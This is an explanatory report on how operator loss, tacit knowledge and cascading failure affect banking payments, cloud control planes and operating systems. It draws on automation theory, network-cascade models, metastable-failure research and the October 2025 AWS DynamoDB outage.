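# Automated banks, clouds and operating systems without their operators: evidence on lost knowledge and cascading failure

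## What operators do in banks, clouds and operating systems

Software does most of the daily work of a modern bank. It approves card payments, moves money between accounts and balances the books, often on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Those computers run operating systems such as Linux and Windows, which let many programs share one machine. Every level has operators, the people who watch, change or repair running systems. They include engineers who answer alarms at night, payments staff who follow up on failed transfers and programmers who write fixes for security holes.

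No large bank or cloud provider has ever lost all its operators at once, so evidence about what would happen without them has to come from single outages, strikes, mass dismissals, laboratory studies and simulations. A card payment is a useful example of what operators do on an ordinary day because it involves banks, clouds and operating systems.

### One card payment, from the till to the operating system

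When a customer taps a card to pay for groceries, the shop's terminal sends the card details to the shop's bank, which passes them through a card network such as Mastercard or Visa to the customer's bank. Software there checks that the card is valid and that the account is open, in good standing and has enough money or credit. Fraud checks also run along the way. This step is called authorisation. Mastercard's network took 130 milliseconds on average to respond, according to *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia write-up of a briefing by Mastercard officials. No person takes part, because the exchange is too fast. The customer's bank guarantees the payment to the shop and commonly places a hold on the customer's balance, as Silicon Canals explains, but no money has yet passed between the banks.

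Payment then takes two steps, clearing and settlement. Clearing is the exchange of transaction records. The shop's system sends its approved payments to the shop's bank in a batch, typically at least once a day, and the network's computers sort tens of millions of these records and work out what each bank owes or is due. In settlement, the banks pay those sums, with dollar payments going mostly over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire-transfer system. Mastercard adds up a bank's debits and credits and moves only the net amount.

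Most banks pay within a few hours of the cut-off. Mastercard watches all day for those that have not, and gives late positions priority for action and review, especially those of $1 million or more. A person has to find out whether the late bank has a broken computer or no money. If it has no money, Mastercard pays the shops' banks from its own reserves, and its agreements allow it to spread a loss too big for those reserves across its other member banks. It had never used that power when Herbst-Murphy wrote in 2013. Details such as cut-off times may have changed since then, but the order of the steps is the same.

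Then each bank updates its ledger, the record of who owns what. Software at the customer's bank matches the cleared record to the hold, removes the hold and posts the amount to the account. Many banks still do much of this in an overnight batch, a long sequence of jobs that post the day's transactions, compute interest and produce the next morning's balances. Each job waits for the one before it. When a job stops halfway, an operator has to work out which records went through and restart from the right place. If the operator restarts too early in the sequence, some customers pay twice. Every day, some payments also match nothing because of a mistyped account number or a duplicate, and payment-operations staff resolve these one by one.

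The bank's programs call cloud services. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* divides most of these services into two parts. The data plane does the service's main job, such as running a server or reading and writing a disk. The control plane creates, changes, lists and deletes these resources. To launch a server, it must find a physical machine with room, connect it to the network, prepare a disk, issue credentials and apply security rules. In *On building scalable control planes*, Van der Merwe (2026), who has worked on control planes at AWS for most of fourteen years, compares one to a thermostat because it keeps measuring what exists against what should exist and correcting the difference.

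AWS designs its cloud so that servers already running should keep running when the control plane fails, a property it calls static stability. The control plane is the system that adds and replaces servers. Capital One, a bank and AWS customer, describes the same separation between running servers and the control plane in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*, written by its engineers. A card payment that arrives during a control-plane failure may well go through if the servers it needs are already up, but the bank cannot add servers or replace dead ones in the meantime. AWS's *Static stability* treats control planes as statistically more likely to fail than data planes, which deliver the service itself, because control planes have more moving parts. If the operators left, much of the cloud would keep running at first, but it would get worse as parts wore out and nobody restored the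 systems that replace them.

Van der Merwe records both what operators do at AWS and which of their jobs have disappeared. EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, relies on a database that records which customer has which machine. When the main copy of that database failed, engineers switched to a standby copy, sometimes after a page at 3 a.m. and with incomplete information. When a security flaw required an update to every host, the whole Cape Town office divided up the machines and worked through them in shifts. Software now does that patching. DSQL, a newer AWS database whose control plane he helped to build, needs no decision about switching over, because each connection runs in its own small virtual machine and a failure affects only that connection. He is praising his own product, but he also says that moving something like EC2's control plane onto DSQL would take years even if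 the work started today.

The operating system is the lowest layer of software discussed here, and it runs from hour to hour without human help. People have to step in when somebody finds a flaw. A maintainer must understand the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and every organisation that runs the system must choose when to install it. AWS's *REL08-BP01 Use runbooks for standard activities such as deployment* lists patching among the routine jobs that a team may do by hand or by script, and stresses that the team must be able to reverse a change safely. An unpatched machine keeps processing payments but becomes easier to break into.

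### The rota, the runbook and what nobody wrote down

Companies use an on-call rota, a schedule of who must answer an alarm and when, so that someone is always ready to respond to a fault. A well-known account is *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook for its site reliability engineers, the staff who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. An earlier version dates from 2015. On-call engineers manage outages and check changes before they reach live systems. They typically have 5 minutes to respond for a service that users see directly and 30 minutes for a less urgent one. These limits are short because a service that promises to be up 99.99% of the time may be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter.

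Small teams operate services with many millions of users. Google calculates a minimum of eight engineers for a team at one site, or six at each of two sites, so that one engineer can be on first call and another on backup without anyone being on call for more than a quarter of their time. The developers who wrote the service usually have their own on-call rota, so they could help too.

Some of what these engineers know is written down in runbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for reaching a specific result, with notes on the tools, the permissions and what to do when a step fails. AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* advises teams to automate their runbooks over time. It lists working from memory and letting runbooks go out of date as common mistakes, presumably because teams make them.

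The rest is tacit knowledge, which *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) defines as practical and often undocumented understanding that people acquire by taking part in the work. An operator may know that a certain alarm can be ignored on the first of the month, or that two particular services must never restart together. Runbooks work best for faults that somebody has seen before. For a new fault, engineers have to reason from their understanding of the system, as AWS staff did in October 2025 when they manually repaired a fault that the company's automation had caused.

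### Two ways to lose operators

Sudden loss occurs when operators become unavailable within hours or weeks, through death, illness, dismissal, strike or resignation. The organisation knows about the loss on the first day and still has its runbooks and machines. Unless the cause was death or illness, it can also contact operators who might come back.

Gradual loss is harder to see because the operators are still in their posts while their skill and understanding fade. This happens because automation does the work, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for why in 1983. Google treats it as a staffing problem, which it calls operational underload. It says that engineers on a service that is too quiet lose touch with it, become overconfident or underconfident, and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs. To counter this, Google puts every engineer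 on call at least once or twice a quarter, has engineers act out past incidents, and holds a company-wide disaster drill every year.

Sudden and gradual loss can also feed each other. In a talk reported in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Resilience Expert*, infrastructure analyst Greg Schulz describes a firm that hands routine troubleshooting to an AI assistant and cuts staff. The experienced people leave before passing on what they know, and the assistant becomes a single point of failure because those who remain cannot judge its advice. Rohde argues more formally that AI output looks like a replacement for skilled people, so managers hire less and the apprenticeship that produced skilled people shrinks. He calls the appearance capability masking and the result capability erosion. Both accounts are still hypotheses about how gradual loss would proceed, since neither source offers a measured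 case. Schulz was giving advice at an event sponsored by a backup-software vendor, and Rohde presents a conceptual synthesis without new data.

### How much of the work AI already does

By the companies' own figures, AI writes a large share of their code. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, stated in its 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in October 2024, with human developers reviewing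 the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The Russian company Yandex claimed an AI share of 90% of new lines for November 2026, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

These numbers do not give an industry-wide figure. Anthropic and Google sell coding tools, so they have an incentive to report high percentages, and Yandex counts lines made "with the help of" AI, which could mean a large or small contribution. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the industry has not been measured. It cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025.

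*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence on who still does what. It uses activity records from 718 firms to compare earlier and later adopters of AI tools. AI agents, which take actions in software by themselves, increased the amount of code, but finished software did not increase as much because human review became the bottleneck. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports 30% more lines of code and 49% more time between submitting a change and merging it. Agents left 23.3% of review comments as of March 2026, so people were still doing most of the checking. This can both preserve and erode operator knowledge, because engineers who review a lot of code stay in contact with the system, but those who are short of time may approve changes that nobody on the team understands.

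The figures from Anthropic, Google and Yandex concern writing code. Operations work is harder to count. Schulz thinks AI can help with jobs such as first- and second-level triage of alarms, health checks, anomaly detection and troubleshooting, but he does not say how many alarms AI now resolves without a person. That number would be more useful here than any share of code.

### The claim as a chain

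The underlying fear is that losing operators would lead to cascading failure, in which one failed component brings down others that depend on it, until payments, cloud services and much else stop working at the same time. This claim has four steps that can be tested separately.

1. Faults arise that automation cannot repair.
2. The people who could repair them are missing, or no longer know how.
3. The failure spreads to other systems.
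4. Replacements do not recover the service in time.

A fault runs the whole chain only if all four conditions hold. If each had an even chance of holding once the ones before it had held, a given fault would run the whole chain about 6% of the time. At the same made-up odds, the chance that at least one of twenty independent faults would do so is nearly three in four. Real faults are not independent, since a missing crew is missing for all of them, so the calculation is only a reason to ask how many serious faults automation leaves unhandled each year.

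Van der Merwe says that EC2 hardware fails constantly, but that almost all of these failures are harmless because software handles them. The first link concerns the remaining failures. In the card network, the agreement that lets Mastercard pass one bank's default on to other banks already gives failure a way to spread, while static stability limits it.

How quickly operators must restore a service varies. A service that promises 99.99% availability has minutes, while a bank that misses settlement may have hours. British supervisors require financial firms to set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption to an important service that the firm says it can allow. Training new operators takes much longer. Most of Google's reliability teams expect a new hire to need three to nine months to be ready for on-call work, according to Google's *On-Call*, which also describes a new team in California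 that took over three services in three months. Four of its seven members were new to the company, but the other three included two experienced engineers. The team had two months of preparation before three of its members began shadowing the outgoing crew's shifts. That crew then served as backup, and a sister team in London already ran the same services. If everyone who knew those services had suddenly left, the new team would have had only the playbooks and its two experienced engineers to rely on.

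## Theory: why automation still needs people, and how unrepaired faults spread

Some faults need a person because designers automate the work they can specify and leave the rest to operators. Lisanne Bainbridge examined the consequences for process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but much of her argument also applies to a bank's overnight batch processing or a cloud provider's control plane.

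### The jobs that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, identifies two ironies in designers' attempts to eliminate operators they consider unreliable. The first is that designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The second is that designers still leave operators every task they could not think how to automate, so operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and perhaps little support for any of them.

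Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, which requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. This loss matters more because a takeover usually means that something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions.

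Bainbridge's point about manual skill applies only loosely to bank and cloud operators, whose work rarely requires physical dexterity, but her point about knowledge fits them better. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that people would retain classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A cloud team whose senior engineers once switched databases over by hand may be in the same position.

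Operators also need to know what the system is doing at the moment. In plants under manual control, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An on-call engineer at Google has no such time to prepare when an alarm sounds.

Monitoring is also hard, because experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Keeping a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that operators must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Nobody can check those decisions in real time. The automation may also compensate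 for a fault so well that the drift becomes visible only when it can no longer be controlled, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Her remedies depend on how quickly the process moves and how much it costs to stop. If stopping costs little, the plant should shut itself down. That works for a single server but not for a bank in the middle of settlement. For other processes, she suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot include faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover those faults either, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator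 training. Google spends on such training when it re-enacts incidents and runs a yearly disaster drill.

Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and did not measure how fast operators lose their skill, which studies of pilots and others have since examined. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for ironies that persisted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and outputs faster than its user can meaningfully review them. The user approves one request after another and gradually stops reading them closely, which they call approval fatigue. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts.

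### What leaves with the programmers

Bainbridge wrote about operators who are still present. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur considered what happens to a program when the people who wrote it have gone. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of a program can explain how it relates to the outside world, justify each part, and see how best to fit in a change.

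He gives two examples. In the first, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. B had the full code, the documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from A. In several major cases, B still proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure, instead of using features that the documentation discussed at length. The members of A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that a mass of additions had made it useless.

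The second case is a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored factory production. The manufacturer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years and diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into difficulties that the manufacturer's staff could easily resolve.

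Naur did not think better documentation would close the gap. To change a program well, a programmer has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he held that no rules can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the resemblance between two faces or tunes. New programmers therefore have to learn by working closely with people who already have the theory. Google's new California team, described earlier, learned this way from an outgoing crew.

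This led him to say that a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. It may go on running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when it needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. By this account, a bank that lost all its programmers overnight would process payments the next morning much as before, but it would run into trouble at the next security hole or change in a card network's message format.

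Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover a theory from documentation alone. He also wrote that people should attempt such a revival only in exceptional situations because it is costly at best, and that a new team would usually do better to rewrite the program. The second position is easier to defend. His evidence was two projects he knew of, and the original experts were available for at least part of both. Without them, the compiler later decayed slowly over ten years rather than stopping suddenly. Restarting a server or restoring a backup also takes much less understanding than rewriting a program, so Naur's argument applies mainly to new faults and to changes.

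### Small faults that combine

Bainbridge and Naur explain why people who could repair a fault may be missing. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why even the people who know a system best may struggle to understand a fault. His book *Normal Accidents* came out in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He summarises the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, where he lists banking and financial systems among the systems the theory covers.

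Perrow classifies systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so trouble in one part soon reaches the next. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that in such a system, several small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls the result a normal accident because it follows from the design, even if it happens rarely.

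Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled each one separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits a person who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

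Perrow describes a dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the top levels can see the whole system and act in time. But complex interactions require local judgement, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Automation is good at the fast central response, but removing the operators also removes the local judgement.

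Researchers of high-reliability organisations replied that some complex and tightly coupled organisations have very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power grid management and fire-fighting teams. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list the traits that these researchers believe explain the low accident rates: agreement on both safety and performance as goals, a culture of reliability that combines central and local decisions, learning from accidents and near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

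Dulac and colleagues partly disagree with both sides. They point out that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling, by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. High-reliability researchers also describe the organisations they study as knowing almost everything technical about what they do, which is hardly true of a large cloud provider. Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Designers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or remove a hazard, and a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody can list every way it might sink.

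AWS's static stability is this kind of loosening, which gives some reason to expect that cloud failures will stay smaller than Perrow's theory might suggest. The high-reliability cases are less reassuring because their good records come from organisations full of trained people who practise constantly and study their near misses. These cases show what operators can achieve, but they provide little evidence about a system that has lost them.

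Perrow himself stresses that everything rarely goes wrong at once. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None was, because the other conditions for disaster were missing. Likewise, a fault that could stop a payment system may do little harm if it happens on a quiet weekend or a backup works.

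### Two networks that need each other

Physicists have studied how failure spreads using models that contain no people. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues asked how much damage two networks can take when each depends on the other. Their example is a power grid and a communication network. The power stations need the computers for control, and the computers need the stations for electricity.

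In the model, a network is a set of nodes with links between random pairs. A node works only if it belongs to its network's main cluster, the largest group of connected nodes. Each node in network A and its one partner in network B depend on each other. When some randomly chosen nodes in A fail, their partners in B fail too. These losses cut other nodes off from B's main cluster, so those nodes and their partners in A also fail. This continues back and forth until no more nodes fail.

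The arithmetic is short. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the share that still works at the end. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the main cluster is e^(−kP). For a single network, a working node must have survived and must have a link to the main cluster:

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

In the coupled pair, the node and its partner must each have such a link, so the bracket appears twice:

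P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

The first equation has a solution above zero only if p is greater than 1/k. The second needs p to be greater than 2.4554/k. With four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 25% of its nodes survive, while the pair needs more than 61.4%. The pair therefore collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes, and the single network only after losing 75%. Solving the two equations for four links gives these figures:

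| Nodes knocked out at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

The single network shrinks smoothly to nothing, while the pair still has nearly a third of its nodes working at the threshold and then loses them all. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, treats this contrast between gradual and abrupt collapse as the distinguishing sign of interdependence. An operator who watched only the share of working nodes would get little warning of the pair's collapse.

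Buldyrev and colleagues also found that when two networks depend on each other, networks with hubs (nodes with far more links than the rest) are more fragile than evenly linked ones. Hubs make a single network tougher because random damage usually misses them. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node fails. In cloud computing, the hubs are a few very large providers.

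These thresholds do not apply directly to banks. The researchers compared their theory with simulated networks, and the basic model has no backups, no repair and no service that can run at reduced speed. Every node depends completely on its partner, whereas a bank may keep a copy of its data with a second provider. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up with almost the same title, also covers partial dependence, in which some nodes can work without the other network. Near the threshold the cascade takes many rounds. If each round took minutes or hours in a real system, operators could use that time to intervene, but a system without operators would lose that chance.

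### Overload that outlasts its cause

In the network model, a node fails because it has lost something it needs. A cloud service can also fail while every part of it works. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A distributed system is a program spread over many computers, and a metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone.

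The most common mechanism is the retry. A program that gets no answer in time sends its request again, which helps if the first message was lost but does harm if the server was merely busy. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Programs resend unanswered requests every four steps. The server catches up after a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit, even though demand has returned to 30. Suppose, for example, that a surge leaves 200 requests unanswered. The server needs almost six steps to work through them, so they time out and add about 50 repeat requests per step. Together with the 30 new requests, the server now receives 80 per step but can handle only 35, and many of its answers go to requests it has already answered.

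An overloaded service can stay overloaded even after its load returns to normal. Charapko (2024), a co-author of the 2021 paper, gives a hypothetical service with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second and a normal load of 750. A spike pushes it into overload, and it recovers only when the load drops below 500. Someone has to turn away a third of the normal load so that the service can handle the rest. Demand might fall that far by itself at night, but programs keep retrying at all hours.

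Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, explain why companies run services so close to overload. A database that can answer 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. This saves money and works well until the cache fails and the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

They also looked for real cases, searching more than 600 public incident reports according to Huang (2022). The paper's abstract gives a total of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, but its main table lists 21. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the cases. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Since companies publish reports mainly about serious incidents, and many reports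 lack detail, the count cannot show how common metastable failures are, but it does show that they account for some of the worst outages.

In more than 55% of the cases, recovery involved cutting the load, for example by dropping requests. Engineers also rebooted servers, added capacity or changed settings. Huang and colleagues consider automated recovery difficult because engineers do not understand these failures well, though their table lists unspecified automation among the remedies for one Azure outage in 2021. They also found that about 45% of triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change, or bugs already in the code. A system that nobody changes would avoid some of these triggers but would have a much harder time recovering from the rest.

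Experts disagree about how new and how tractable the problem is. Brooker (2021), writing on his blog, thinks the 2021 paper overstates its novelty, since control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such feedback loops. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) describe metastable failures as rare exceptions and say that automatic mechanisms handle the vast majority of cloud failures. Those mechanisms include timeouts and retries, which clear most faults without a person but are also the usual reason the remaining overloads persist.

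Farahbakhsh and colleagues think that better design can remove much of the danger. In their simulation, the failure disappears if the server handles new requests before retries, or if programs wait longer before each retry. They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the software that keeps enough servers running began to oscillate, so the automation that does repairs can itself fail. They redesigned that software and proved that the new version withstands a defined class of shocks. They call their method a modest first step, and people still have to apply it to each system before the operators leave. They report that only drastic measures such as a restart have stopped failures already under way.

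### A month without repairs

A calculation with invented numbers shows what repair contributes to a system of many parts. Suppose that a payment needs ten services, and that each service develops a fault every 200 days on average. The faults occur at random and independently. Each one stops its service completely, and only people can fix it.

If operators take four hours per repair, each service is down for a sixth of a day in every 200 days. It works 99.92% of the time, and all ten work together about 99% of the time. If nobody repairs anything, the chance that one service is still running after t days is e^(−t/200), which is 86% after 30 days. The chance that all ten are still running is then 0.86 to the tenth power, or about 22%. A payment needs all ten, so its chance of success falls below one half after two weeks.

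Redundancy helps a great deal, mostly by delaying failure. If each service has two independent copies and needs only one, the chance that both have failed after 30 days is about 2%, and the payment succeeds 82% of the time. The success rate still falls to 22%, but after about 93 days instead of 30.

Two copies are rarely independent, though. They may share software, a cloud provider or a login system. Suppose half of each copy's faults affect both copies at once.

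| Ten services in a row | Four-hour repair | 30 days, no repair | 90 days, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each | 99% | 22% | 1% |
| Two independent copies | over 99.99% | 82% | 24% |
| Two copies, half of faults shared | 99.6% | 45% | 7% |

While operators are present, the second and third rows barely differ, so a bank could have a serious shared weakness for years without it showing in its availability figures. The calculation also leaves out the equipment for switching between copies, which Perrow would count as another part that can fail.

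If all ten services could fail only through one shared component, a payment would succeed 86% of the time after 30 days, because there would be one thing to break instead of ten. But when that component broke, payments would stop at the same moment for every bank that relied on it. Banks that stop receiving money may then hold back their own payments, a form of gridlock that researchers study with financial stress models.

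The calculation depends most on the invented rate of one fault in 200 days. If half of the faults came from operators' changes, and those changes stopped when the operators left, the 30-day figure with one copy would rise from 22% to 47%. The rate could also climb over time as disks fill up, security certificates expire and attackers find holes that nobody patches. Many real faults slow a service down without stopping it, which makes the calculation too pessimistic for the first weeks. Operators might also take much longer than four hours to repair an unfamiliar fault, which would lower the figure for normal times.

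### When changes arrive faster than people can check them

With gradual loss, repairs still happen but come later and later. Suppose that a team can review 100 software changes a day, that changes arrive at random and that some take longer to review than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time in days from submission to the end of the review is 1 divided by the difference between daily capacity and daily arrivals. With 80 changes a day, that is a twentieth of a day, or 72 minutes. With 95 changes, about 19% more work, it is four times as long, at a fifth of a day, or nearly five hours.

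Above 100 changes a day, the average wait keeps growing. At 110, the backlog grows by ten changes a day, so after a month 300 are waiting and a new change waits three days. Losing staff has the same effect. If 30% of the reviewers leave a team that receives 80 changes a day, its capacity drops from 100 to 70, and the backlog again grows by ten a day.

Such a queue may explain the longer merge times that Chen and Stratton found at firms with AI agents, although the reviews might also have become harder. A team near its limit can seem to be keeping up until a modest rise in work or a few resignations overload it.

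A team over its limit can review the urgent changes first, much as Farahbakhsh and colleagues have their server handle new requests before retries. Security fixes then get through and the rest wait. The team can also review everything more quickly, which shortens the queue but brings back the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If neither works, the backlog may start to make itself worse, because late fixes lead to incidents that take reviewers away and delay the remaining fixes further. Nobody has shown that a review team can get stuck this way as a server can, but the backlog of security patches in 2026 makes the possibility worth taking seriously.

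## Outage reports from clouds and operating systems

After a large outage, the company responsible sometimes publishes a post-incident report on what broke and how its staff repaired it. These reports are the most direct evidence of what operators can do when automation fails. AWS, Facebook (now Meta) and the security company CrowdStrike each published one after an outage that stopped services around the world. All three outages needed people to end them. AWS staff needed a deep understanding of the system, Facebook staff needed physical access to the machines, and CrowdStrike's customers had to make millions of simple repairs.

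### AWS, October 2025: an empty address record

Late on 19 October 2025, AWS's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region, a large group of data centres. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so they failed too. DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) reported that apps such as Snapchat and Duolingo had trouble connecting. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the event lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours. These times, and those below, are Pacific.

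The fault was in DNS, which turns a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. DynamoDB's addresses change constantly, so software maintains them. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, run in separate groups of data centres and write the latest plan into DNS. One copy would be enough, and the other two are there in case it fails.

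AWS describes how two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor caught up and wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come into use, and DynamoDB's address record became empty.

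Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer with 20 years at Amazon, explained the delay at an AWS conference. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and the slow one failed to get it several times in a row, waiting after each attempt.

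The next plan should have filled the empty record almost at once, but a safety feature prevented this. With every update, an Enactor also saves a pointer to the plan it is replacing, so that an operator can undo a bad change. If the pointer cannot be saved, the update fails too. The plan being replaced no longer existed, and the code could not handle a pointer to nothing, so every later update failed. AWS writes that the situation "ultimately required manual operator intervention to correct". By this account, the record would have stayed empty until someone fixed it.

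Lorin Hochstein's blog post *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing update and the pointer for undoing changes. Engineers had added all of them to make the system more reliable. This is close to what Perrow calls a normal accident.

After the outage, AWS engineers built a mathematical model that let a computer check every state the system could reach. The original design turned out to be correct. Later changes had introduced the race condition, so checking the design at the start would not have caught it. Naur's compiler also deteriorated through later additions, although Howard does not say whether the DNS system's first programmers had left.

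### How engineers restored the record

The small DynamoDB team responsible for DNS received hundreds of alarms and needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. The engineers had identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. The plans had long random identifiers, which work well for machines but slowed down tired people comparing them at night.

The engineers' repair tools were a bigger obstacle. The team had practised for cases where the system could not move forward, but many of its tools needed a working Enactor, which was the part that had broken. Howard says the team could have repaired DNS without these tools but worked faster by fixing some of them first. The team finished that step by 1:15 a.m. and restored all of the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as the empty answer stored on their machines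 expired.

The engineers knew by then that they were dealing with a race condition, but not exactly how it happened. Every AWS region ran the same software, so by 5:38 a.m. they had switched off DynamoDB's DNS automation in all of them. They had a tested fix on 22 October, installed it in the first region on 24 October and had the automation running everywhere again by 28 October.

DynamoDB therefore ran worldwide for about a week with this automation frozen. Howard says this was tolerable because his team adds capacity weeks or months before it needs it. A frozen system can evidently keep running for some time, which is encouraging for anyone worried about losing operators. But somebody had to recognise that freezing the automation was safer than leaving it on, and staff were available throughout to make urgent changes by hand.

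After the outage, engineers gave Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, the logs from three machines and asked for the sequence of events. It picked out a failure that occurred more than half a minute after the outage began, which was an effect and not the cause. Howard still found it useful because it narrowed the search and does not get tired of reading logs. The engineers used it again to compare their mathematical model with the live code. It found the differences that led them to the race condition, along with others that were only simplifications in the model.

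### The collapse that followed the repair

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., but the outage lasted almost twelve more hours. AWS spent most of that time restoring EC2, its server-rental service. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that it manages that machine. It renews the lease by checking the machine every few minutes, and these checks need DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases began to expire. Servers that customers had already started kept running, as AWS had designed them to under its principle of static stability, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

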